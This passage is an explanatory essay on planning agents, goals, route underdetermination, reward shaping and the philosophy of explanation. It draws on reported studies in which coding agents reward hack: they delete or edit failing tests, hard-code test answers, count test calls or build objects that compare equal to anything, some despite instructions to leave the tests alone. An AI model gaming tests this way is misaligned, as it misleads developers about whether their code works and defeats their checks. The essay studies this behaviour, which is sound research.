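# Does a goal determine the route? How planning AI agents come to follow one action sequence among many

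## Goals, plans and routes

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding actions that lead from the present situation to a desired one, called the goal. There are usually several ways to reach a goal. A traveller who has to be in Rome on Friday can fly or take the train, and a programmer who has to sort a list can use any of a dozen methods. People who instruct an AI system mostly state a goal and leave the actions to the system, which is much of the reason for using one. Someone who knows the instruction may therefore still not know what the system will do, and this matters most when only some of the ways to reach the goal are harmless.

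Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, to get a program to pass its tests. The tests are short pieces of code that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The agent can fix the fault in the program, but it can also change the expected results or delete the tests that fail. After any of these changes, the next test run shows no failures. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer as saying that a coding assistant "just casually deleted my test file".

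To measure how often this happens, Zhong and colleagues altered tasks from two standard coding benchmarks so that a test contradicted the task's written description. In one task, a function has to count certain integers, and the correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. An agent that follows the description must fail such a test, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut. GPT-5, the strongest of the 2025 models in the experiment, passed 54% of one set of multi-file tasks, despite instructions to leave the tests alone and to stop if it found a flawed one. Given the same files and instructions, different models took different shortcuts. Some edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test input and returned the required answer, code that counted how often the test had called it and answered accordingly, or an object that compares as equal to anything.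 On those multi-file tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their shortcuts, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time.

These tasks have no honest solution, so the figures do not show how often an agent takes a shortcut when a repair would have worked. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) took problems from one of the same benchmarks and made it easy to write the expected answers into the program or edit the test files. They still observed OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code engaging in explicit reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for). In *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 larger tasks ranging from file parsers to operating system kernels, some agents memorised the visible tests in a lookup table. Agents also showed a milder pattern that is harder to classify,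 in which they built features one by one that did not share state and so failed to work together.

### States, actions and routes

In *Discrete Planning*, a textbook chapter, the roboticist Steven LaValle (2006) gives the simplest formal version of a planning problem. A *state* is one distinct situation of the world. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. If the agent takes action *u* in state *x*, a transition function *f* gives the next state, *x′* = *f*(*x*, *u*). The planner must find a finite sequence of actions that leads from a given initial state to any one of a set of goal states.

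A *route* is one such action sequence together with the states it passes through. A *plan* is a route that the agent represents, or otherwise settles on, before carrying it out. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent that follows a policy also produces a route, but the policy covers situations the agent may never meet. If the policy gives several actions some probability, two runs from the same start can take different routes. LaValle uses "plan" for both a fixed sequence and a rule that makes the action depend on the state. Separating the two terms is useful for trained systems, because training produces a policy and the system may or may not also form a plan.

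The person who models a problem chooses how much each state records. LaValle advises leaving out irrelevant details, such as which light bulbs are on in China when the problem is to move a robot in France. The choice affects what counts as a difference between routes. Suppose that each state of the coding task records the full contents of every file. The goal set "all tests pass" then contains states with a repaired program and intact tests, and also states with a broken program and no tests. The instruction leaves open which of these states the agent reaches, as well as how it gets there. If the state recorded only the number of failing tests, the model would treat the two outcomes as the same state, even though the files on the developer's computer would differ.

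A smaller example avoids that complication because it has a single goal state. An agent starts in the top left corner of an empty five-by-five grid and must reach the bottom right corner. Each square has a pair of coordinates, which count the squares to the right of the start and the squares below it, so the start is (0, 0) and the goal is (4, 4). The agent has four actions, which move it one square right, down, left or up, and none can take it off the grid. The shortest routes take eight moves. One runs along the top row and then down the right-hand side, another alternates between right and down, and there are many more. The grid is a smaller version of LaValle's example, in which a robot on an endless tiled floor has to get from (0, 0) to (100, 100). LaValle makes the problem more interesting by shading some tiles as obstacles, and the same can be done here.

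### Success tests and quantities to maximise

A goal can take two forms, which differ in how much they leave open. *Planning Algorithms* (LaValle, 2006) calls them feasibility and optimality. Feasibility requires only a plan that reaches a goal state, however inefficiently. Optimality requires a plan that also does best on some stated measure, such as time or fuel. A feasibility test doesn't rank the routes that pass, so on the grid, an agent that wanders for forty moves and ends at (4, 4) succeeds as fully as one that takes eight. A quantity to maximise does rank routes, though several may tie for first. LaValle observes that in many applications it is difficult even to formulate the right quantity, and that for most of the problems in the book, finding any feasible plan is hard enough.

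Reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, works with quantities. The feedback is the *reward*, one number after each action. The value of a route is its *return*, the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a *discount*: a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the rewards are *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, the return is

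*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Only the next reward matters when γ is near 0, while distant rewards count almost in full when γ is near 1. The study notes *Reinforcement Learning* describe the "reward hypothesis" as a core axiom of the field. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a reward signal.

If the hypothesis holds, a success test is a special case in which the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else. Without a discount, every route that reaches (4, 4) has a return of 1. With γ = 0.9, a route that arrives on the eighth move has a return of 0.9⁷, about 0.48, and one that arrives on the tenth has 0.9⁹, about 0.39. The discount adds a preference for speed, perhaps unintentionally, since an engineer may well choose γ to make learning stable and never think of it as part of the goal.

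### Stated, intended and learned objectives

The word "goal" also covers three things that can differ. The *stated goal* is the objective people write down for the system, in words, as a success test or as a reward function. The *intended outcome* is what those people wanted when they wrote it. The *learned objective* is the outcome a trained system's choices actually aim at. In the coding case, the stated goal might be "get the tests to pass" and the intended outcome a program that works. The learned objective could match either or neither. For example, a model might have learned in training to produce whatever its users are likely to accept.

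DeepMind's safety researchers drew a similar division in 2018. Analytics India Magazine reports two of their terms, the "ideal specification", meaning the wishes of the people in charge, and the "design specification". In *AI and safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Rob Alexander (2018) gives a third, the "revealed" specification, and contrasts it with the ideal one. He adds that such discrepancies also occur outside machine learning, and even outside software. If a revealed specification is taken as a description of how the system behaves, someone who attributes a learned objective to the system goes slightly further, claiming that the behaviour is aimed at something and so predicting what the system would do if its usual route were blocked.

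*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on what it means for an AI system to pursue a goal, sketches one way a trained system's objective could differ from the one in its training program. Training searches a very large space of possible systems for one that scores well. It may find a system that is itself optimising something related to, but different from, the training score. As long as the same actions satisfy both objectives, the score does not reveal the difference. The essay calls its discussion of this possibility "extremely imprecise and vague", and it does not estimate how often the two objectives diverge.

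An experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows how hard it is to infer a learned objective from behaviour. They varied the instructions on one set of single-file tasks with contradictory tests. The loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all tests, and a second version left out the part about passing. Both forbade changes to the tests. GPT-5 and o3 took shortcuts in more than 85% of cases under either version, so they kept passing the tests even when the stated goal didn't mention it. This suggests that they had learned passing tests as an objective. However, the agents could submit up to ten times and received reports of failed tests between attempts, so they might reasonably have concluded that the developer wanted the tests to pass. Under the strictest instructions, which were to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.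 GPT-5's drop fits a misjudged instruction better than a fixed drive to pass tests. The result for o3 is more compatible with such a drive but doesn't prove it.

### What makes something a planning agent

A *planning agent* is a system that chooses its actions at least partly by where they lead. If a program searches explicitly, anyone can check that it does this by reading the code. On the grid, breadth-first search, one of the methods in LaValle's chapter, keeps a queue of squares that at first holds only the start. The program takes the first square from the queue and checks whether it is the goal. If not, it tries each action from that square and adds each square it has not reached before to the back of the queue, with a note of the square it came from. When the square it takes is the goal, the program recovers its plan by following the notes back to the start. Because squares leave the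 queue in the order they joined it, the program examines all plans of seven moves before any plan of eight, so the first plan it finds is as short as any.

The order in which the program lists its actions determines which of the shortest plans it finds. If "right" comes before "down", the program returns four moves right and then four down, and if the order is reversed, it returns four moves down and then four right. The goal and the search method are the same in both cases. LaValle notes that depth-first search, which always extends the newest square, also tries actions in whatever order they happen to be defined.

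A trained neural network consists of many numbers adjusted by training, with no queue to read, so whether it plans has to be inferred from its behaviour or from a study of its internal workings. Inferring planning from behaviour is an old idea. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. Both move straight towards their object if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card for ever, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo finds a way round, "by scaling the wall or otherwise". James wrote that the filings' path is fixed and accidents determine whether it reaches the end, whereas with the lover "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified ...". He took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark by which people recognise a mind.

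The same contrast appears on the grid if the third square of the top row is an obstacle. An agent that replays a stored sequence of four moves right stops against it, as the filings stop at the card, while a search program run again goes down a row first and still reaches the goal. This ability to change route is evidence that the goal is fixed, but it tells us much less about which route the agent will take. Romeo's desire for Juliet likewise doesn't determine how he gets past the wall, which the words "or otherwise" leave open.

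James also gave grounds for doubting the test. He reported that a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot, and that if that foot is cut off, the frog will often use the left. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord acts with a purpose. James declined to say whether they were right, and in his next chapter he conceded that an outside observer might be unable to tell automatic acts from voluntary ones, because both kinds suit their ends.

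*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives a modern version of the difficulty, using two players of noughts and crosses. One works out its best move by looking ahead through the possible replies, and the other looks up its move in a huge table that covers every position. They play identically. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the player that looks ahead is still optimal, but the one with the table loses to almost anybody. Somebody's goal went into making the table, as a reply under the essay points out, but the player itself need not contain that goal.

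*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, distinguishes two senses in which a system can be goal-directed. It is goal-directed in the behavioural sense if assuming a goal helps to predict what it does, and in the mechanistic sense if its inner workings divide into a representation of a goal and a process that pursues it. A maze-solver that uses good rules of thumb may behave like one that searches the maze, so goal-directedness in the first sense does not establish it in the second. One commenter objected that two such solvers would behave alike only in the mazes that somebody had tried. An observer who wants to know whether a trained network plans can test it in mazes unlike those it was trained on, or look inside it for representations of steps it has not yet taken.

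## When a goal fixes the route and when it leaves it open

An observer who knows that a system plans, and knows its exact goal, may still be unable to predict which route it will take. The more plans tie for best, the less the observer can infer from the goal. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025), a paper on automated planning, defines a state as a set of facts and counts a plan as successful if it ends in a state that contains every fact in the goal, whatever else that state contains. In the coding task, plans that delete the failing tests therefore count as successful, as do plans that repair the program.

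The *optimal set* consists of the policies or plans with the best score on a given objective. If the objective is only to succeed, every successful plan is in the set. If the objective is a quantity such as discounted return, the set usually contains only some of the successful plans, but it can still contain more than one.

The best value, on the other hand, is always unique. Let *V*(*s*, π) be the return that an agent can expect if it starts in state *s* and follows policy π. The best value is the largest of these numbers:

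*V*ₘₐₓ(*s*) = the maximum of *V*(*s*, π) over all policies π

The best return available from a state *s*, written *V*ₘₐₓ(*s*), is a single number, but more than one policy may achieve it. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the best return available after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A policy is optimal if, in every state it reaches, it takes only actions for which *Q*(*s*, *a*) equals *V*ₘₐₓ(*s*). If several actions meet this condition, the policy can take any one of them or choose among them with any probabilities.

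*CAMEO* (Alami Chehboune, Llorente and colleagues, 2022) points out that most reinforcement learning research aims at a single optimal policy. It introduces a method that samples many policies, and maps the squares that 100 of them visited on a small grid and on a walk beside a cliff. The policies took the shortest paths most often, but they also took others with appreciable frequency. Because the agent lost one point per move, the longer paths scored lower, so the experiment is better evidence of variety among successful policies than among optimal ones. *A simple toy coherence theorem* notes that all policies are optimal if every final state has the same value and nothing along the way counts.

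### Counting the routes on the grid

On the empty five-by-five grid, a shortest route consists of four moves right and four moves down, in any order. Choosing which four of the eight moves go right determines the route, so there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 shortest routes. Picking one of 70 equally weighted routes takes log₂ 70 ≈ 6.1 bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities.

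The goal does not determine how likely the agent is to take each shortest route. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin wherever right and down both lead towards the goal. It takes the route along the top row and down the side with probability 1/16, because after four moves right it has no choice left. The staircase route, which alternates between right and down starting with right, has a probability of only 1/128. This agent is optimal, and so is one that takes the same shortest route every time. There are also far more optimal policies than shortest routes, because a policy specifies a move even for squares the agent may never visit. Right and down are equally good on 16 squares, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies that never randomise and are optimal from every square.

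A discount removes detours from the optimal set, but the 70 eight-move routes still tie because the return depends only on the number of moves. Every move changes the sum of the agent's coordinates by one, and the sum has to go from 0 to 8, so the next shortest routes take ten moves. There are 1,540 of these. With γ = 0.9, each returns 0.39, compared with 0.48 for an eight-move route, and the eight-move route also returns more for any other γ between 0 and 1.

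Obstacles can change the number of shortest routes while the goal stays the same. Suppose a wall fills the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right corner, except for a gap at the centre, (2, 2). There are six shortest ways to reach the centre and six to get from there to the goal, so 6 × 6 = 36 routes remain. A straight wall across the middle row, with the same gap, leaves only 9, because the agent must enter the gap from the square above and exit to the square below.

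On the empty grid, a small penalty for each turn leaves 2 routes, right and then down or down and then right, since every other route turns at least twice. To apply this penalty, the engineer has to add the agent's direction of travel to the state, because a square's coordinates don't record which way the agent was moving when it arrived. Adding a rule that right comes before down leaves 1 route, even if nobody prefers it to its mirror image. This rule does the same job as the order in which a search program lists its actions. Both are examples of a *selection rule*, which is whatever picks one route from those the goal allows. The turn penalty is also a selection rule, unless somebody actually wanted fewer turns, in which case it is part of the goal.

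| Grid and objective | Best routes | Bits left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty grid, discounted reward on arrival | 70 | 6.1 |
| The same, with a diagonal wall open at the centre | 36 | 5.2 |
| The same, with a straight wall open at the centre | 9 | 3.2 |
| Empty grid, with a small cost per turn | 2 | 1 |
| Empty grid, with a cost per turn and right before down | 1 | 0 |

Larger tasks leave the route much more open. In LaValle's original example, where the robot must get from (0, 0) to (100, 100), there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ shortest routes on an open floor. Identifying one of them takes about 196 bits, although the goal is hardly longer to write down than for a smaller task. Most planning problems are too irregular for a formula, so a program has to count the plans. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) presents a tool that counts the plans of a given length and outperforms other methods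 on tasks with more than 10 million plans. Exact counting is very hard in general. Questions about the significance of a particular action are also hard, but much easier than a full count.

### What every successful plan shares

Even where many routes tie, the goal makes some states or steps necessary. A *landmark* is a state or step that every successful plan must pass through. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), a thesis on inferring an agent's goal from its actions, distinguishes fact landmarks, which must be true at some point in every valid plan, from action landmarks, which the agent must perform at some point. With the diagonal wall, being at the centre, (2, 2), is a fact landmark. Even a route with detours must pass through it, because the coordinate sum must equal 4 at some point and the centre is the only open square where it does. No particular move into the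 centre is an action landmark, since the agent can enter from the left or from above. With the straight wall, the move down into the gap is an action landmark.

Both definitions refer to the initial state as well as the goal. On the empty grid, the only landmark squares for the same goal are the start and the goal itself, so the centre is necessary only because of the wall. The available actions also affect what is necessary. If a coding agent can edit the test files, changing the program is not a landmark for passing the tests. If it can't edit them or interfere with the tests in any other way, it has to change the program. Even then, it doesn't have to repair the program, because it can write code that recognises the test input and returns the expected answer.

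The thesis also uses landmarks to infer an agent's goal from its actions. Passing a landmark of a goal is evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal, but the evidence is weak if many other goals share the landmark. Researchers have explored this possibility by studying what optimal policies do under randomly drawn rewards.

A goal requires some steps and excludes others. Every successful route on the empty grid has at least four moves right and four moves down, and with discounting, no optimal route includes a move left or up. The objective also ranks routes whose returns differ. An optimal agent with γ = 0.9 will never take ten moves when eight are enough, however it chooses among the eight-move routes.

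### Changing the reward without changing the optimal set

An engineer can sometimes change the reward for every move without changing the best routes. An agent that earns a reward only on arrival may wander for a long time before it gets any useful feedback, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way to speed up learning. This is called *reward shaping*, and *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) warns that an arbitrary addition can alter the optimal policy. Suppose the grid agent earned 0.1 for each move towards the goal and lost nothing for moves away from it. Without a discount, it could step forwards and backwards for ever and collect an unlimited total, which is more than it could earn on any route that reaches the goal.

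In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The engineer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, and adds to the reward for a move from *s* to *s′* the amount

*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Along a route through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

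The two γΦ(*s*₁) terms cancel, and so does every later pair, which leaves only −Φ(*s*₀) and the last term. If the potential is 0 at the goal, the last term is 0 and only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. With discounting, the same holds for a route that never ends, as long as the potentials are bounded. Every route from the same start therefore gains the same amount.

If the potential on the grid is minus one eighth of the number of moves still needed, it is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, and every route gains exactly 1. The eight-move routes rise from 0.48 to 1.48 and the ten-move routes from 0.39 to 1.39, so the 70 eight-move routes still tie for first place. Because all values shift equally, the whole ordering of policies stays the same, not just which ones are best, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic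 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common statement that a loop brings no shaping reward. Single moves around a loop can bring positive rewards, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping.

The theorem has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) reproduces. For any addition to the reward that does not have the potential form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no optimal policy of the altered problem is optimal in the original one. An engineer who doesn't know the environment in advance therefore has no guarantee that solving the altered problem will also solve the original. The penalty per turn does not have the potential form. It did no harm on the empty grid, where it reduced the optimal routes from 70 to 2, because those two were already optimal. On a map where the shortest route has many turns and a slightly longer one is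 nearly straight, it could make the longer route optimal.

The guarantee also has conditions. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the 1999 result covers problems that never end and problems with an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave. If a run stops after a fixed number of moves, the last potential may not be zero, and the total then depends on where the agent ends up. The paper also cites a 2022 finding by Behboudian and colleagues that one extension of the method, which converts arbitrary shaping rewards into potentials, can change the optimal policy.

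Two reward functions can thus give different numbers for every move and still make exactly the same routes optimal. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour cannot tell which of the two the engineer wrote. The choice of function may still affect which of the tied routes a learning agent finds, because each function gives the agent different feedback.

### Can a more detailed goal always fix the route?

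One objection is that the grid leaves 70 routes open only because its goal is vague, and that a sufficiently detailed goal would always leave one. This is partly right, because a goal can concern more than the final state. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and an outcome can include what happens along the way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines utility on whole trajectories. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) defined it on histories of states and treated it as external to the agent, defining the problem that the agent's designer has to solve. People often have goals about what happens before the final state, such as getting a parcel delivered without damage to anything on the way.

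However, such a function can be arbitrarily detailed. On the grid, a designer can assign 1 to a single staircase route and 0 to everything else, and the optimal set then has one member. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the general version, which others had used before. For any policy, he defines *U*(*h*, *a*) as 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every step and any other behaviour earns less, so every policy maximises some utility function. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

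In this construction, the goal fixes the route only because the designer has already chosen one of the 70 staircases and written it into the goal. The 6.1 bits needed to specify that choice are now in the utility function instead of the selection rule, so explaining why the agent takes this route means explaining why it has this utility function. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves a related result about Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this definition in the class of all computable environments, so the criterion cannot be used to choose between policies there.

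Changing the situation shows the difference between a detailed goal and a restated route. Suppose an obstacle appears in the top right corner of the grid. An agent that aims to arrive with as few turns as possible now goes down first and then right. If its goal was instead the exact history of four moves right, then four moves down, every available route scores 0, so the goal doesn't predict which one the agent will take. Shah's function avoids this problem by covering every possible history, but that makes it the policy written in another notation. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, also by Shah, holds that a goal should predict behaviour in new circumstances and that "the particular policy" should therefore not count as one. Shah admits to having no theoretical way to distinguish the two.

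One proposal is to compare the lengths of programs that predict the behavior. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* compares two such programs for the twitching robot. One prints "it twitches again" over and over, while the other models the universe and works out which twitches have the highest utility. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so attributing a utility function to the robot gains nothing. *bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* likewise concludes that expected utility theory predicts almost nothing without some added measure of complexity. A turn cost passes this kind of test because it can be stated in a few words that apply to every map. But length is a matter of degree, and neither proposal gives a point at which a detailed goal becomes a description of the route.

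Coherence arguments show that if an agent's choices fit no utility function, some other strategy beats the one it is following. In debates about AI risk, some people concluded from this that any sufficiently intelligent system must pursue goals. Shah replied that this doesn't follow, since the twitching robot has a utility function too. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* answers that an argument that rules out no behaviour can still matter if it makes some behaviour more likely. That answer is compatible with Shah's construction, because it concerns which utility functions real systems tend to have, and the construction assumes nothing about that. Shah also expects an explicitly represented utility function to be relatively simple and to lead to goal-directed behaviour most of the time.

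### When the outcome is easier to predict than the moves

An observer can also fail to predict a route that the goal does fix. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes not knowing what moves Garry Kasparov would make against a lesser grandmaster, while still expecting Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the next turn but confidently expects to arrive. Alignment researchers call this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It arises when an observer knows a more capable agent's goal but would have to be as capable to work out the agent's moves.

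Vingean uncertainty can arise even when only one action is best. In some chess positions exactly one move wins, so the rules, the position and the aim of winning determine the move. A weak player who is watching still can't name it, but only because they can't do the calculation. Similarly, Leike says that in planning, where the true environment is known, the optimal policy is mathematically clear and the difficulty is finding a reasonable solution with limited computation.

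Other chess positions have several winning moves, and the goal of winning does not rank them. A program that estimates each move's value on a fine numerical scale will rarely produce an exact tie, so its estimates usually determine which winning move it plays. Someone who knew the program in enough detail could predict that move, just as someone who knows the order in which the breadth-first search lists its actions can predict which of the 70 routes it will return.

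To separate underdetermination from unpredictability, imagine an observer with unlimited computing power who knows the goal, the situation and the available actions, but nothing else about the agent. This observer can find the only winning move in a chess position, but still has 70 candidate routes on the empty grid. The drive to the airport could be like either example, since there may be one fastest way that the passenger doesn't know, or several equally fast ones. The coding agent is more clearly like the grid. Even with unlimited computing power, a developer couldn't deduce from "get the tests to pass" that the agent will delete a test, because a repair satisfies that instruction just as well.

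## What explains taking one route rather than another

A developer who finds that a coding agent has deleted a failing test will want to know why. "Because its instructions were to get the tests to pass" is a true answer, but it would have been equally true if the agent had repaired the program. The developer wants to know why the agent did one of these things and not the other. Let A and B be two routes to the same goal, and suppose that the agent took A. The argument that the goal cannot answer the developer's question runs as follows:

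1. The goal is compatible with A and with B, and ranks neither first.
2. An explanation of why the agent took A rather than B has to cite something that favoured A.
3. The goal did not favour A.
4. So the goal does not explain why the agent took A rather than B.

The first premise concerns the content of the goal, and the third concerns the goal's effect on the agent. Philosophers call a question of the form "why this rather than that?" *contrastive*, and its answer depends on which alternative "that" refers to. On the empty grid with a discount, the goal explains why an optimal agent takes eight moves rather than ten, but not why it goes right first rather than down.

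### Objections to the premises

Even if two routes are never exactly tied, whatever favors one of them need not come from the goal. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, an essay on how reasons explain action, cites Leibniz as holding that some prevailing reason always prompts the will, even if it is a complex mix of causes that only God and the angels could know. But if a chess program scores one winning move slightly above another, the goal of winning doesn't account for the difference.

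If "the goal" means the outcome the developer intended, it included keeping the tests. But that makes the deletion harder to explain, because the agent deleted the test even though the repair fit that outcome best.

Chance poses a problem for the second premise. Suppose the coin-tossing agent on the empty grid takes the staircase route, although the route along the top row was at least as likely. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis accepted that people can explain the outcome of a chance process by describing its causes, but denied that they can explain why it had that outcome rather than another. If Lewis was right, nothing, including the goal, explains why the agent took the staircase rather than the top row. In practice, something usually does explain it, because a computer's coin tosses normally come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and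 a different seed would have sent the agent another way.

Bridges doubts that an explanation of an action has to address the alternatives. In Bridges's example, someone drives downtown and says it was to get a haircut. When asked why they didn't take the train, they blame the new timetable, and when asked about the timetable, they blame the mayor's budget. Each answer bears on why they drove, and the explanation is complete once the questioner has learned what they wanted to know, which is often after hearing about the haircut. Bridges adds that the question of why someone did one thing rather than another may have no answer, even though it can be asked.

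This objection doesn't refute the numbered argument, whose conclusion is only about the contrast. It does rule out the stronger conclusion that the goal doesn't explain the action at all. "To get the tests to pass" is a good answer to someone who asks what the deletion was for, but not to someone who already knows that and wants to know why the agent didn't repair the program.

The third premise is most open to doubt when the agent is a language model, because the model responds to an instruction's wording as well as its meaning. "Make every test pass" and "make sure that no test fails" allow the same routes, but the second might make deletion more likely, perhaps because similar phrases preceded deletions in the model's training text. The wording of the goal would then have made A more likely. However, the developer could change the wording without changing which routes succeed, so the wording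 would be acting as a selection rule.

### What the complete cause fixes

Even if the goal alone doesn't determine the route, the goal and other factors together may. The breadth-first search program returns the same route every time it runs on the same map with the same goal. The goal, the map, the starting square, the search method and the order in which the program lists its actions together leave only one possible result.

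Kment's *Causation* describes two ideas on which philosophers have built most theories of causation. One is that causes necessitate their effects, so the effect must follow once the causes are in place. The other is that causes make a difference to their effects. The complete cause of the program's route necessitates it. The goal alone does not, but it does make a difference. When the goal is in the bottom right corner, the order of the program's list of actions determines the route. If the goal moves to the top right corner, the program returns four moves right, whichever action comes first in the list. The goal therefore influences the route by excluding most routes and by determining whether the order of the list matters.

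A language-model agent can take different routes from the same starting point, because it usually draws each piece of its output at random from probabilities that the network computes. If an engineer fixes the random draws and everything else about the computation, the agent will repeat its route. A developer's inability to predict what the agent will do therefore doesn't show that its behaviour has no cause, or that the cause can't be found.

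### Functional equivalents

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel found a similar gap in explanations that appeal to functions. Biologists and anthropologists often explain an organ or a custom by what it does for the organism or the society. *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959) lays out the reasoning behind such explanations. A system is working properly, which it can do only if some need is met. A certain item would meet that need, so the item must be present. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show only that some item sufficient to meet the need is present, and it could be a different one. For example, a beating heart circulates the blood, but so would a suitable pump. Hempel called such substitutes *functional equivalents*, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton.

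In the coding task, the agent needs a test run without failures. Deleting the test is only one way to get that, so nobody can infer from a clean run alone that the agent deleted the test.

The inference becomes valid if nothing else could meet the need, as with a landmark. On the grid with the straight wall, the goal and the wall explain why an agent that reaches the goal moves down into the gap, but not how it gets to the square above the gap.

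Hempel also thought that functional explanations needed evidence of self-regulation, meaning that the system tends to meet the need by one means or another. A search program's design provides this evidence, because the program keeps trying plans until one passes the goal test or none are left. We can therefore expect it to find a successful route if one exists, but Hempel's point still applies, because we can't tell from the goal alone which route it will be.

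### Reasons as causes

People explain each other's actions by citing wants and beliefs. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that such reasons could not cause anything, and a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson was mainly responsible for ending that consensus. In the paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he analyses a reason as a *pro attitude*, such as a want, towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that a particular action is of that kind. The want alone doesn't select an action, because, as Davidson observes, indefinitely many actions would satisfy someone's want to turn on a light. On this causal reading, which Alston (1986) called the dominant one, the cause is the agent's present attitude, not the future state it is directed at.

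Suppose the coding agent has one internal state that functions like a desire for the tests to pass and another that functions like a belief that a deletion would make them pass. If it also has a state that functions like a belief that a repair would work, it has the same form of reason for either route.

Davidson's main argument for treating reasons as causes is that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the poisoning. The reason for which they acted is the one that caused the action. A coding agent might similarly have learned to aim both at passing tests and at finishing in few steps. Deletion serves both aims, but only the second would explain why the agent preferred it to a longer repair.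 An experimenter could test whether that aim caused the choice by giving the agent a task in which the repair takes fewer steps than deletion.

A want can last for hours, so it doesn't explain why somebody acts at a particular moment. In Davidson's example, a driver wants the whole way to arrive safely, but raises an arm to signal when he notices the turn. Events like noticing the turn can also explain a choice of route. If the agent opened the test file before it had located the fault in the program, that may be why it deleted the test, even though its goal stayed the same.

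A goal can explain an agent's route even without a law that predicts routes from goals. Davidson points out that someone can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Similarly, a developer can know that the agent deleted the test because of the instruction, even if they couldn't have predicted the deletion from it.

### Program explanation

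A fact can explain an event without specifying how the event came about. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed this idea in *Program Explanation* (1990), using the example of a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. Particular molecules hit the glass and broke the first bonds. But the temperature also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecules or other were almost bound to do the same. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs for* the cracking, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures a result without being one of the electrical events that produce it. Someone who knew only which molecules broke the bonds would not know that the flask would almost certainly have cracked even if those molecules had missed.

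The search program's goal explains in this way why it arrives at (4, 4). Whatever order it lists its actions in, and whatever happens in the computer's memory, it will find an eight-move route there. The goal and the search method together program for that outcome, but not for the right-then-down route, because they would have produced down-then-right if the actions had been listed in reverse order.

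But an explanation of the contrast doesn't have to describe individual memory operations either. "The program tries right before down" also describes a general condition that ensures a result, and it would hold for the same search written in another programming language or run on another machine. The selection rule can therefore be as general as the goal. Whether a fact explains the contrast depends on whether changing it would have changed the route from A to B, not on how general or detailed it is.

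### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske separated two questions that people often confuse when they ask why something behaved as it did. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate them with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The rising temperature bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. Dretske calls this the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is whatever led someone to connect the thermostat to the garage door rather than to the furnace or the doorbell. Perhaps the owner wanted to cool the house, or to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring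 causes.

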